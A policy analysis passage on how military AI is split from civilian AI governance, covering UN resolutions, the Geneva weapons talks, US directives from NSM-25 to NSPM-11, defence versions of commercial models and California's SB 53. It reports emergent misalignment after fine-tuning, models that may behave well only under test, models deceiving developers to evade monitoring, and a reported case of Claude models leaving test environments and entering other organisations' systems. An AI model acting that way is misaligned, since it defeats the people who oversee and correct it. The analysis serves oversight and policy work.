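Meetings created some pressure for a while. Endorsements of the Declaration rose from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 45 within two weeks, without China, according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. They had reached 54 by the first plenary in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). States formed three working groups at the plenary. The United States and Bahrain took the one on assurance, which was to work on the Declaration's most technically complex principles, according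 to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). That group would have been a natural place to ask how measures H to J apply to language models. But the whole process stopped in 2025 with the change of US administration, according to Just Security.

### How the United Nations divided the subject

The General Assembly drew the line between the tracks more explicitly than any summit.

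| Resolution | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions |
| 78/265 | March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, non-military only | Adopted without a vote |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions |
| 79/239 | December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions |
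| 79/325 | August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, non-military only | Adopted without a vote |
| 80/58 | December 2025 | AI in the military domain | Adopted, with the United States against |
| 80/23 | December 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Adopted, with no nuclear-armed state in favour |

The United States drafted General Assembly resolution 78/265, which excludes military AI by defining safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as systems in the non-military domain. All its recommendations, including testing before deployment, therefore apply only to non-military systems.

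Resolution 79/325 applied the same limit to two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The panel can assess the evidence that models deceive their testers, but its mandate does not allow it to assess what such deception would mean at a military headquarters.

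Six months of consultations for the civilian Dialogue's 2026 session drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most groups of contributors ranked safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the ability to develop and use AI.

The UN's talks on military AI have less institutional support than its civilian ones, and no standing panel of scientists. In resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea brought from the REAIM process, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, because talks in Geneva already covered those. If any UN process covers a language model that ranks targets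 for an officer, it is this one. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process in 2025, and resolution 80/58 provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva the following June.

#### What states said about the division

None of the big military powers has published a full argument for splitting the subject this way, but their statements suggest some reasons. Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against resolution 79/239. Russia prefers the Geneva convention, where the consensus rule gives it a veto.

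The United States supported resolution 79/239 in 2024 but opposed its successor a year later. According to Just Security, its delegates said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". They also called determining the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. This argument is about command authority, but it extends well beyond the armed forces. In February 2026, the United States also opposed the appointment of the civilian panel's members.

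China's stance is less clear. It supports UN talks on AI in general, but analysts whom Wang cites found it more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that the United States and China disagree over how large a role the UN should have in governing AI.

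The voting record fits the second explanation, that organisers leave out military AI to keep rival states participating. The General Assembly adopted both founding civilian resolutions without a vote, while every military resolution in the table divided its members. Within one month, the United States and China also endorsed the civilian text in New Delhi and declined the military one in A Coruña. But both powers endorsed the Hague text, so they can agree on military AI when the wording is loose enough. The New Delhi text asked for little more than voluntary measures, and would probably have been easy to sign whether or not it excluded military AI.

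### The Geneva talks and the November 2026 conference

The Geneva expert group had a mandate until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be binding. The convention's review conference then had to decide what came next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on new rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision.

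Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the agency reports agree with the main points. The majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text no longer mentioned either.

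The states finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The instrument could be a treaty or something much weaker. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), and each can veto the result. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". The diplomat's judgement seems about right, since the mandate could have lapsed.

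Even the strongest proposal would not have restricted most military uses of language models. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside them.

The weak outcome may also hinder the one UN process that covers such systems. Early in 2026, Just Security expected that anything short of a full negotiating mandate in Geneva would bring loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. It thought states would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process, on military AI in general. If so, the effort to regulate autonomous weapons could delay work on decision support for some years.

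### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later. Unlike most texts in this section, it applies whatever model a state uses, because it restricts who takes the decision and does not refer to the technology. A state cannot satisfy it by showing that its model passed every test, and it will not go out of date when a more capable model appears. It is useful protection against a misaligned model because it does not depend on anyone detecting the misalignment.

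But the statement covers only the final decision. Presidents base that decision on warnings, assessments and options that their staff prepare, possibly with AI. If a model produced a false warning of incoming missiles, or left the less drastic options off a list, a human would still make the decision and the statement's terms would be met. The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration had gone further, calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the drafters dropped that clause before November of that year.

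States have repeatedly failed to agree on the wider limit. The 2024 REAIM text revived it, but China did not endorse that text, though it accepted the narrower statement with the United States two months later. China may have objected to the wider wording, or it may have preferred to deal with Washington directly. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, which RSIS attributes to nuclear-armed states' dislike of any conditions on their arsenals. This explanation is incomplete, because the United States had endorsed the 2024 wording. But the vote on resolution 80/23, which Mexico introduced to address AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, supports the general point, since every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

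## United States directives for civilian and national security AI

The United States also wrote separate AI rules for civilian and national security uses, although both fell under a single government. The president directs both the civilian agencies and the armed forces, so no treaty prevented a single set of rules, and no rival state had to be kept in negotiations. For about two years, the government also tried to make the two sets compatible.

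### Civilian rules with a military exclusion

Both the civilian and national security directives come from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write rules on how federal agencies use AI. It excluded from those rules any AI that forms part of a national security system, the legal category for government computer systems used for military or intelligence work, and left that AI to a separate presidential memorandum.

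OMB's director issued the civilian rules the following March in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10. The rules required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to follow minimum practices wherever AI affects people's safety or rights. They excluded AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System".

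This exclusion covers national security systems, not whole departments. The Pentagon counts as a covered agency, so its other AI fell under the civilian rules. Its reporting requirements were lighter, since it could release totals while most agencies had to publish a list of their AI uses.

Public commenters on the draft wanted a narrower exclusion. According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which responded to the comments, some feared that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and so shield AI used in policing or immigration. Others asked what would happen to systems that do both national security and other work, or that civilian and intelligence agencies share. Some wanted no special treatment for the Pentagon.

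OMB answered that its legal authority did not extend that far. This was correct, but the main limit on its authority was the president's own order, which the president could have written differently. Congress had also written exemptions into the Advancing American AI Act, which places no requirements on intelligence agencies and does not require the Pentagon to list its AI uses. Limits on legal authority explain some of the European exclusion but very little of the American one, because the president and Congress had power over both civilian and national security AI.

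### NSM-25 and its framework

Biden issued the promised memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it directed agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to manage the risks. The detailed rules are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which required every federal use of AI to be covered by either M-24-10 or the Framework itself. On paper, there was no gap between the two sets of rules, whereas the EU's AI Act does not cover military use.

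The Framework bans nine kinds of use. Most of the bans protect individuals, for instance from being tracked for their political views, and several cover only what was already unlawful. Two concern combat directly. Agencies may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they have rigorously tested it for that purpose and trained staff oversee the estimates. They also may not remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. American diplomats had dropped nearly the same words from the Political Declaration a year earlier, so the United States set a broader limit at home than it asked of other countries. The Framework also ordered US forces to adhere to the Declaration's measures, turning a political promise into a presidential instruction.

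Below the bans comes a category of "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks. The Framework lists examples, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and leaves autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- write down its purpose, expected benefits and possible failure modes, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives;
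- assess the data behind it, or obtain a description from the supplier if the agency couldn't see the data;
- test it in a realistic setting, and have someone not directly involved in its development evaluate it for the planned use, "to the extent practicable";
- train the operators, guard against over-reliance, and settle which people were accountable;
- keep monitoring it once in use.

If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

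The language model at a military headquarters might rank people or buildings as possible targets. If it ranks people as suspected terrorists, the Framework presumes that the use is high-impact. If it ranks buildings, no listed example clearly fits, and the agency would have to decide whether the ranking is a principal basis for the strike. It very likely is, although a commander could call it one input among many. If the model estimates how many civilians are inside, the condition on casualty estimates also applies.

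These rules would have caught many problems. But the tests they require focus on the planned use, as the Political Declaration's do, so they could miss a model that slants its rankings only in unusual circumstances. The duty to document failure modes allows an official to look for such a tendency, if the official thinks of it.

A chief AI officer could also waive any of the practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, by finding in writing that the practice would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon had to publish a yearly count. The count would not have shown the public which systems had skipped which tests, but a sudden rise would have given Congress a reason to ask questions.

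NSM-25, Biden's October 2024 memorandum, expects shared, multi-purpose systems to take over many jobs from "individual bespoke tools". By then, the White House had dropped the outdated assumption that military AI is narrow and purpose-built, but it still kept separate rules for civilian and national security AI. The assumption may have shaped the principles of 2020 and 2021, but it can't explain why the American split continued after the White House dropped it.

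### The bridge through a civilian institute

The Framework governed uses of AI, while NSM-25 relied on the civilian track to test the models themselves. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute's unclassified tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". Within 180 days it was to test at least two frontier models, including for their ability to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. FedScoop reported at the time that the institute already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

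Other agencies would run classified tests in parallel, with the National Security Agency (NSA) covering offensive cyber threats and the Energy Department covering nuclear and radiological ones. They had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommended fix to the developer. The company that trained the model could therefore learn of a weakness found in classified testing and correct it for both military and civilian customers. Few other arrangements on either the military or the civilian track provide a comparable channel.

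However, NSM-25 did not let the institute judge whether a system was fit for the government's own national security work, including military use. The agency that wanted to use the system made that judgment, based on whether the application worked. The institute evaluated whether the underlying model was dangerous in the hands of the public. Its findings went to the national security adviser and, as appropriate, to other agencies, so an official could have considered both assessments. But the Framework's minimum practices did not require anyone to read the institute's results before fielding a system built on the same model.

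### The exclusion survives a change of president

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A new order (White House, 2025) started a review of everything agencies had done under the old one. Revocation did not by itself cancel those actions, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. NSM-25 formally stayed in place for another 16 months.

The civilian rules changed first, in April 2025, when OMB's new director replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), puts much more weight on speed and on removing bureaucratic obstacles. It keeps chief AI officers, inventories and minimum practices for high-impact AI, and it requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks.

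It also keeps the military exclusion word for word, changing only the footnote. Young's footnote referred to the coming national security memorandum and to existing Pentagon and intelligence policies. Vought's lists the same policies but omits the memorandum, NSM-25, although it was then in force.

Two administrations that disagreed about most AI policy thus agreed on this sentence. The simplest explanation is that secrecy and command authority matter to any president, whatever their view of AI safety. Inertia may also explain some of the agreement, since officials revising a memorandum tend to leave uncontested parts unchanged.

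### NSPM-11

Trump replaced the national security directive, NSM-25, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the Framework. The new memorandum has four pillars.

*Adoption* means getting frontier models to national security staff "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers wherever possible, and customised or government-built AI where security or the mission rules that out. *Assurance* means that agencies must test AI and that it must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", terms the memorandum defines. Suppliers must also not be able to switch off or alter a system without the government's approval. *Accountability* means that agencies may not use AI for censorship,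 ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads are answerable for compliance.

The pillars are broad, and most of the practical content is in documents that Trump ordered others to write. These were due on 3 September 2026 (90 days) and 3 October 2026 (120 days).

| Document | Who writes it | Due | What NSPM-11 provides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September | Nothing |
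| Update of Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of War | 3 September | Nothing |
| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | Classified |
| Roadmap for computing resources, including a test range | President's science adviser and OMB | 3 September | Nothing |
| Updated procurement processes | Secretary of War and intelligence chiefs | 3 October | Nothing |
| Joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October | Publication after White House review |
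| Standard testing methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Publication after review, "where appropriate" |

Both dates have passed, but that alone does not show what agencies must now do, and for several of these documents outsiders may have no way to find out. The annex is classified, the testing methods may be too, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the governance policy, whereas Biden's memorandum required officials to make the Framework public. Outsiders also could not enforce a missed deadline in court, because NSPM-11, like most such memoranda, creates no legally enforceable rights.

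#### How close to the civilian rules

The governance policy matters most for the split between the tracks because it takes over the Framework's role. Under Trump's order, it "should maximize consistency" with the rules for other government systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". NSM-25 similarly called for the Framework to be "as consistent as possible" with OMB's policies, with similar qualifications. Both presidents therefore wanted the national security rules to resemble the civilian ones but allowed them to differ.

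The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems with four members, each acting through a subordinate: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA. OMB, which writes the civilian rules, therefore also has a seat on the committee that writes the military ones, and NSPM-11 makes OMB's director jointly responsible for the policy.

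If the new policy follows M-25-21 closely, it could look a lot like the Framework, with a category of high-impact uses, minimum practices, and a duty to stop using AI when agencies can't control the risks. It could also require much less, because "to the extent appropriate" allows a wide range of outcomes. Even a policy fully consistent with M-25-21 could omit any check on the underlying model, because M-25-21 regulates how agencies use AI, and a different part of the civilian track examines frontier models before release.

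#### Risk strategy, test range and testing methods

Three of the other tasks could fill that space, at least in part.

The joint risk strategy has the most promising name, but its stated purpose is the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of important AI systems. These are the standard goals of computer security, which are to keep information secret, prevent tampering and keep the system running. The strategy is meant to set baseline security practices, and the memorandum defines AI security as protection of the technology. This scope covers an adversary who poisons a model's training data. It is much less clear that it covers a model that misbehaves without an adversary, although the strategy could include that under "risk management".

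The test range could be more useful. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, and realistic missions, classified data and military networks would make the two harder to tell apart. But the 90-day deadline applied only to the roadmap. Building the range depends on money from Congress, and the memorandum does not specify what the range would test for.

The standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation are probably the best opportunity. If the services shared a common method, they would not each have to invent their own, and it would outlast any single contract. The same order also covers keeping high-security systems up to standard over time, which matters for models that suppliers update every few months. The NSA, the Pentagon and the intelligence chiefs decide whether these methods test for misaligned behaviour or only for accuracy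 and resistance to attack.

Agencies must also prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which is close to what civilian researchers would call alignment work. This requirement came with no deadline or budget.

### What changed

| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Adoption with safeguards, and leadership on international norms | Faster adoption, with assurance and accountability |
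| Civilian institute | Leads voluntary testing of frontier models | No role |
| Testing for military use | Each agency, following the Framework | National security agencies, with standard methods to come |
| Banned uses | Nine, in the Framework | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Listed, with minimum practices and waivers | Left to the new governance policy |
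| AI and nuclear decisions | A human stays in the loop for critical actions | Not mentioned |
| Link to civilian rules | "As consistent as possible" | "Maximize consistency", where appropriate |
| Suppliers | Wide range and open competition | Several suppliers, none able to disable a system |
| International norms | Promotes the Political Declaration | Not mentioned; shares intelligence on foreign AI with allies |

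The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives the administration's case for the change. It claims that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single vendors. The complaint about vendors fits the text of NSM-25 badly, because Biden told a procurement working group in it to aim for a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. Agencies may still have ended up dependent on one supplier.

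*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives separate assessments by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. Nguyen sees a real shift in who does the testing. Biden routed frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body on a voluntary basis, Nguyen writes, whereas Trump "brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract".

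Testing for military use was already in-house, because NSM-25 expressly left it to the agencies. NSPM-11 removed the civilian institute from the national security rules, and its addressees do not include the Commerce Department, which houses the institute. Companies still have a channel to the government under NSPM-11, through the NSA. It is mainly for protecting their models from theft and copying, although it may include joint exercises in attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Voluntary arrangements for civilian testing also remain. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that an executive order three days earlier had set up a voluntary regime for cutting-edge models. NSPM-11 does not refer to that order. The government therefore still deals with both civilian and national security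 AI, but it has withdrawn NSM-25, the one document that joined them.

Nguyen's point about contracts is partly a forecast. NSPM-11 mentions contract clauses as a way to stop suppliers from disabling systems, and it orders testing but does not specify that contracts must require it. Crowell & Moring also expects the four pillars to become contract requirements, which seems likely. Contracts could put pressure on suppliers that voluntary testing can't, because a supplier that refuses a test loses the sale. But the customer, which is under orders to move fast, could drop the requirement. Nguyen lists independent evaluation as one way to check the new standard. The memorandum does not mention it, though the Framework had at least called for a reviewer from outside the development team.

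Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds "more continuity than change". Both memoranda hold a human chain of command responsible for what AI does, and officials already expected an update of Directive 3000.09. He questions whether this White House will follow its own text. He seems right that the principles carried over, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise finds that the human accountability and civil liberties language survived. But the article also reports that the layers of review before deployment were removed, and it finds no reporting duty or oversight body to back the accountability pillar. A commander who fielded an untested high-impact system without a waiver would have broken a specific rule under the Framework, but under NSPM-11 alone would have failed a general duty, and someone would have to notice the failure.

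Opinion outside government was divided too. Writing for an advocacy group, Rocco welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, citing its updated military policies and its plans to hire technical staff. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had rescinded the Framework's bans and minimum practices and put no comparable framework in their place.

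That is accurate as a description of June 2026. The rescission of the Framework took effect at once, but the replacement governance policy was not due for 90 days, so in the interim agencies had only the Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' own older policies. Whether the loss is permanent depends on the replacement, which could restore most of the bans or none of them. The nuclear clause is the one to look for, because M-25-21 is a civilian document with no reason to cover nuclear weapons, and a policy written only to be consistent with it would leave the clause out.

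EPIC also objects that the privacy wording refers to the rights of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to many non-citizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot take those rights away, and its ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens. But an analyst deciding what a model may search will probably read the memorandum before the case law, and could easily assume that only citizens have these rights.

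## Commercial models adapted for defence customers

Under NSPM-11, national security agencies are to prefer commercial models, and the leading developers had already changed their own rules to allow such use. But defence customers often get a somewhat different model from the one the public uses, and published safety tests mostly cover the public version.

### From bans to contracts

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. An army could now use OpenAI's models for paperwork or cyber defence without breaking the terms, but whether it could use them for targeting depended on how the ban was interpreted. By December 2024, OpenAI was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

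Meta made a narrower change in November 2024, when it exempted US agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama licence. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta had published the models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so anyone could download and run a copy, and a licence does little to restrain someone who already has the weights.

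Google made its promise in 2018, when employees protested against its work on Project Maven. It said it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. It dropped these limits in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Anthropic had made a smaller change in June 2024, when it let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept other restrictions, two of which later led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

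The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million and paid for prototypes for both combat and office work. By May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google had signed agreements with the Pentagon on the use of their models.

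### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to bring commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Claude until the dispute with Anthropic.

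The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil, its version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, as a "familiar commercial experience" tailored to military needs. It supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. All three models have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT received its approval after months of security testing. An Impact Level rating covers how a service protects data, so it is not evidence that the model behaves well.

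Classified work started earlier and on separate systems. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Some agencies were already using them. The company said these models refused less often when given classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were more proficient in languages important to national security.

By September 2026 the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said the move was about 90 percent complete, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Work on the Maven targeting system had moved to other models months earlier. Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Vincent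 describes the replacements as "military-tuned", which could mean anything from a new set of instructions to retraining on classified documents.

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, because the leading supplier may change every month. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it also means that the model inside a military system may change often. A safety finding about one company's model is very weak evidence about its replacement.

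Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track with different data, different rules and capabilities that outsiders cannot measure. The evidence since then is mixed. GenAI.mil offers products closely related to public ones, and the Pentagon has added commercial suppliers, both of which count against a split. Military tuning points towards one, however, and the more of it there is, the less useful public test results are to a military user.

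### What changes between the public and the defence version

A developer might test a public model, publish the results, and then prepare a copy for an intelligence headquarters. The developer could change the copy in up to five ways, each of which would make a different part of the published results less applicable to the copy.

Adaptation might start with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as old intelligence reports. This changes the model's weights, so in principle any earlier measurement of its behaviour could be out of date. The effects can extend well beyond the subject of the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, such as that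 AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Intelligence reports are unlike sabotaged code, and most fine-tuning has no such dramatic result, but the experiment shows why a developer should repeat its tests for deception and similar tendencies after fine-tuning, even when the new training data are unrelated to those tendencies.

The developer may also loosen refusals, because a model that declines to explain how a nerve agent works is of little use to an analyst who studies chemical weapons. This change could undermine earlier findings about the risk of misuse. Companies released some models in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse, and the case for release depended partly on those safeguards. If the defence version lacks them, the case has to depend on something else, such as the vetting of users. Vetting may well be adequate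 for a few hundred cleared analysts, but it would be a much weaker basis for a portal with 3 million potential users.

System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's first message. They do not change the model's weights, and an administrator can rewrite them in minutes. An instruction such as "the user is authorised; give one clear recommendation" could suppress the warnings and doubts that evaluators saw in the public version. ChatGPT Mil also includes custom GPTs, which let users save their own instructions and files for a repeated task. A portal of that size could soon contain thousands of variants, too many for anyone to evaluate each one fully.

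A model that only chats can mislead its reader, but one with access to databases, messages and code can act on a mistake or a hidden tendency before anyone has read its answer. A finding that a model is safe as a chatbot therefore doesn't show that it is safe with these tools. Access to tools on GenAI.mil seems uneven. One official told Vincent in September that other software could not call the portal's models, and that the official could not build agents there or use the models in an inbox. Yet in July the portal's own task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

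Finally, the customer may run the model on a closed network. On its public service, a developer can scan conversations for misuse, notice odd behaviour and replace the model quickly. On a classified network it may see none of the conversations, and under NSPM-11 it needs the government's approval to alter the system. Any earlier judgement that monitoring would catch the remaining problems then holds only if the customer does the monitoring. A vendor cannot repair a model whose weights the government holds, but it cannot withdraw the model either, which is why Grogan argues that open-weight models suit governments best.

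Isolation does have safety benefits, because it makes a model harder to steal and keeps it off the internet. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A well-isolated military network would block that route, but a model could still reach the systems inside the network.

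Misalignment risk is probably worst when a model is fine-tuned and then deployed on a closed network, because fine-tuning can introduce a misaligned tendency and the closed network can keep the developer from ever hearing about it.

### When a safety framework requires new tests

Company safety frameworks could deal with this by requiring new tests for each altered version, but the early frameworks tied new assessments mainly to gains in capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

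A defence version could be less cautious or less honest than the public model without being more capable, and then neither trigger would apply. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 came closer to covering this case, because it also included significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they meant that an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. Loosening a model's refusals for use on a closed network would fit that description, but OpenAI decides which changes are significant. The companies revise these documents often, so the exact triggers change.

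A developer can test more than its framework requires. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it said the models had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. The announcement included no results, so outsiders could not tell whether adapting the models had affected their behaviour.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made the frameworks a legal requirement. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database, reproduces the law's text. The main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework for their frontier models and comply with it.

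The framework must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
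- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last of these describes an extreme case of misalignment, and the "user" could be an army. But the definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The table lists the provisions that matter most for a defence version.

| Subject | Wording | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Due before or at the release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | What counts as substantial, which the developer's own framework determines |
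| Catastrophic risk | Excludes risk from lawful federal activity | Whether a model's misbehaviour during a lawful operation is part of that activity |
| Incident reports | Due within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | How a developer would discover an incident on a network it cannot see |
| Redactions | Allowed for national security; the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can | Whether readers would learn that a defence version exists |
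| Federal contracts | The Act gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with one | What the contracts require |

The exclusion for lawful federal activity has at least two plausible readings. On a broad reading, it removes every risk that arises while the armed forces use a model lawfully, so a developer could leave military operations out of its assessment. On a narrow reading, it removes only the harm that the government lawfully causes, such as the deaths of enemy soldiers in an airstrike. The assessment would still have to cover the risk of a model evading its operators, because the government did not choose that behaviour. The narrow reading seems to fit the purpose of the law better, but the word "from" is ambiguous, and a developer with a defence contract has a strong incentive to prefer the broad reading.

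On either reading, the Act seems to require developers to report some incidents in military use. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The federal exclusion is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it does not apply to this clause, which does not use that term. If a developer learned that loss of control of its model in military use had killed someone, it would apparently have to report the incident, unless federal secrecy law or its contract prevented it from doing so.

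The clause on deception is narrower. It covers a model that deceives its *developer* to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It would not cover a model that deceived only the officers using it.

Whether a fine-tuned model needs a new report also depends on who does the fine-tuning. A developer that substantially modifies its own model has to publish a new report when it releases the result. A contractor that fine-tunes the same model is probably not a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. So the contractor would owe no report, and the original developer could say that it had released only the unmodified version. European law leaves a similar gap for customers who retrain a model with modest computing power.

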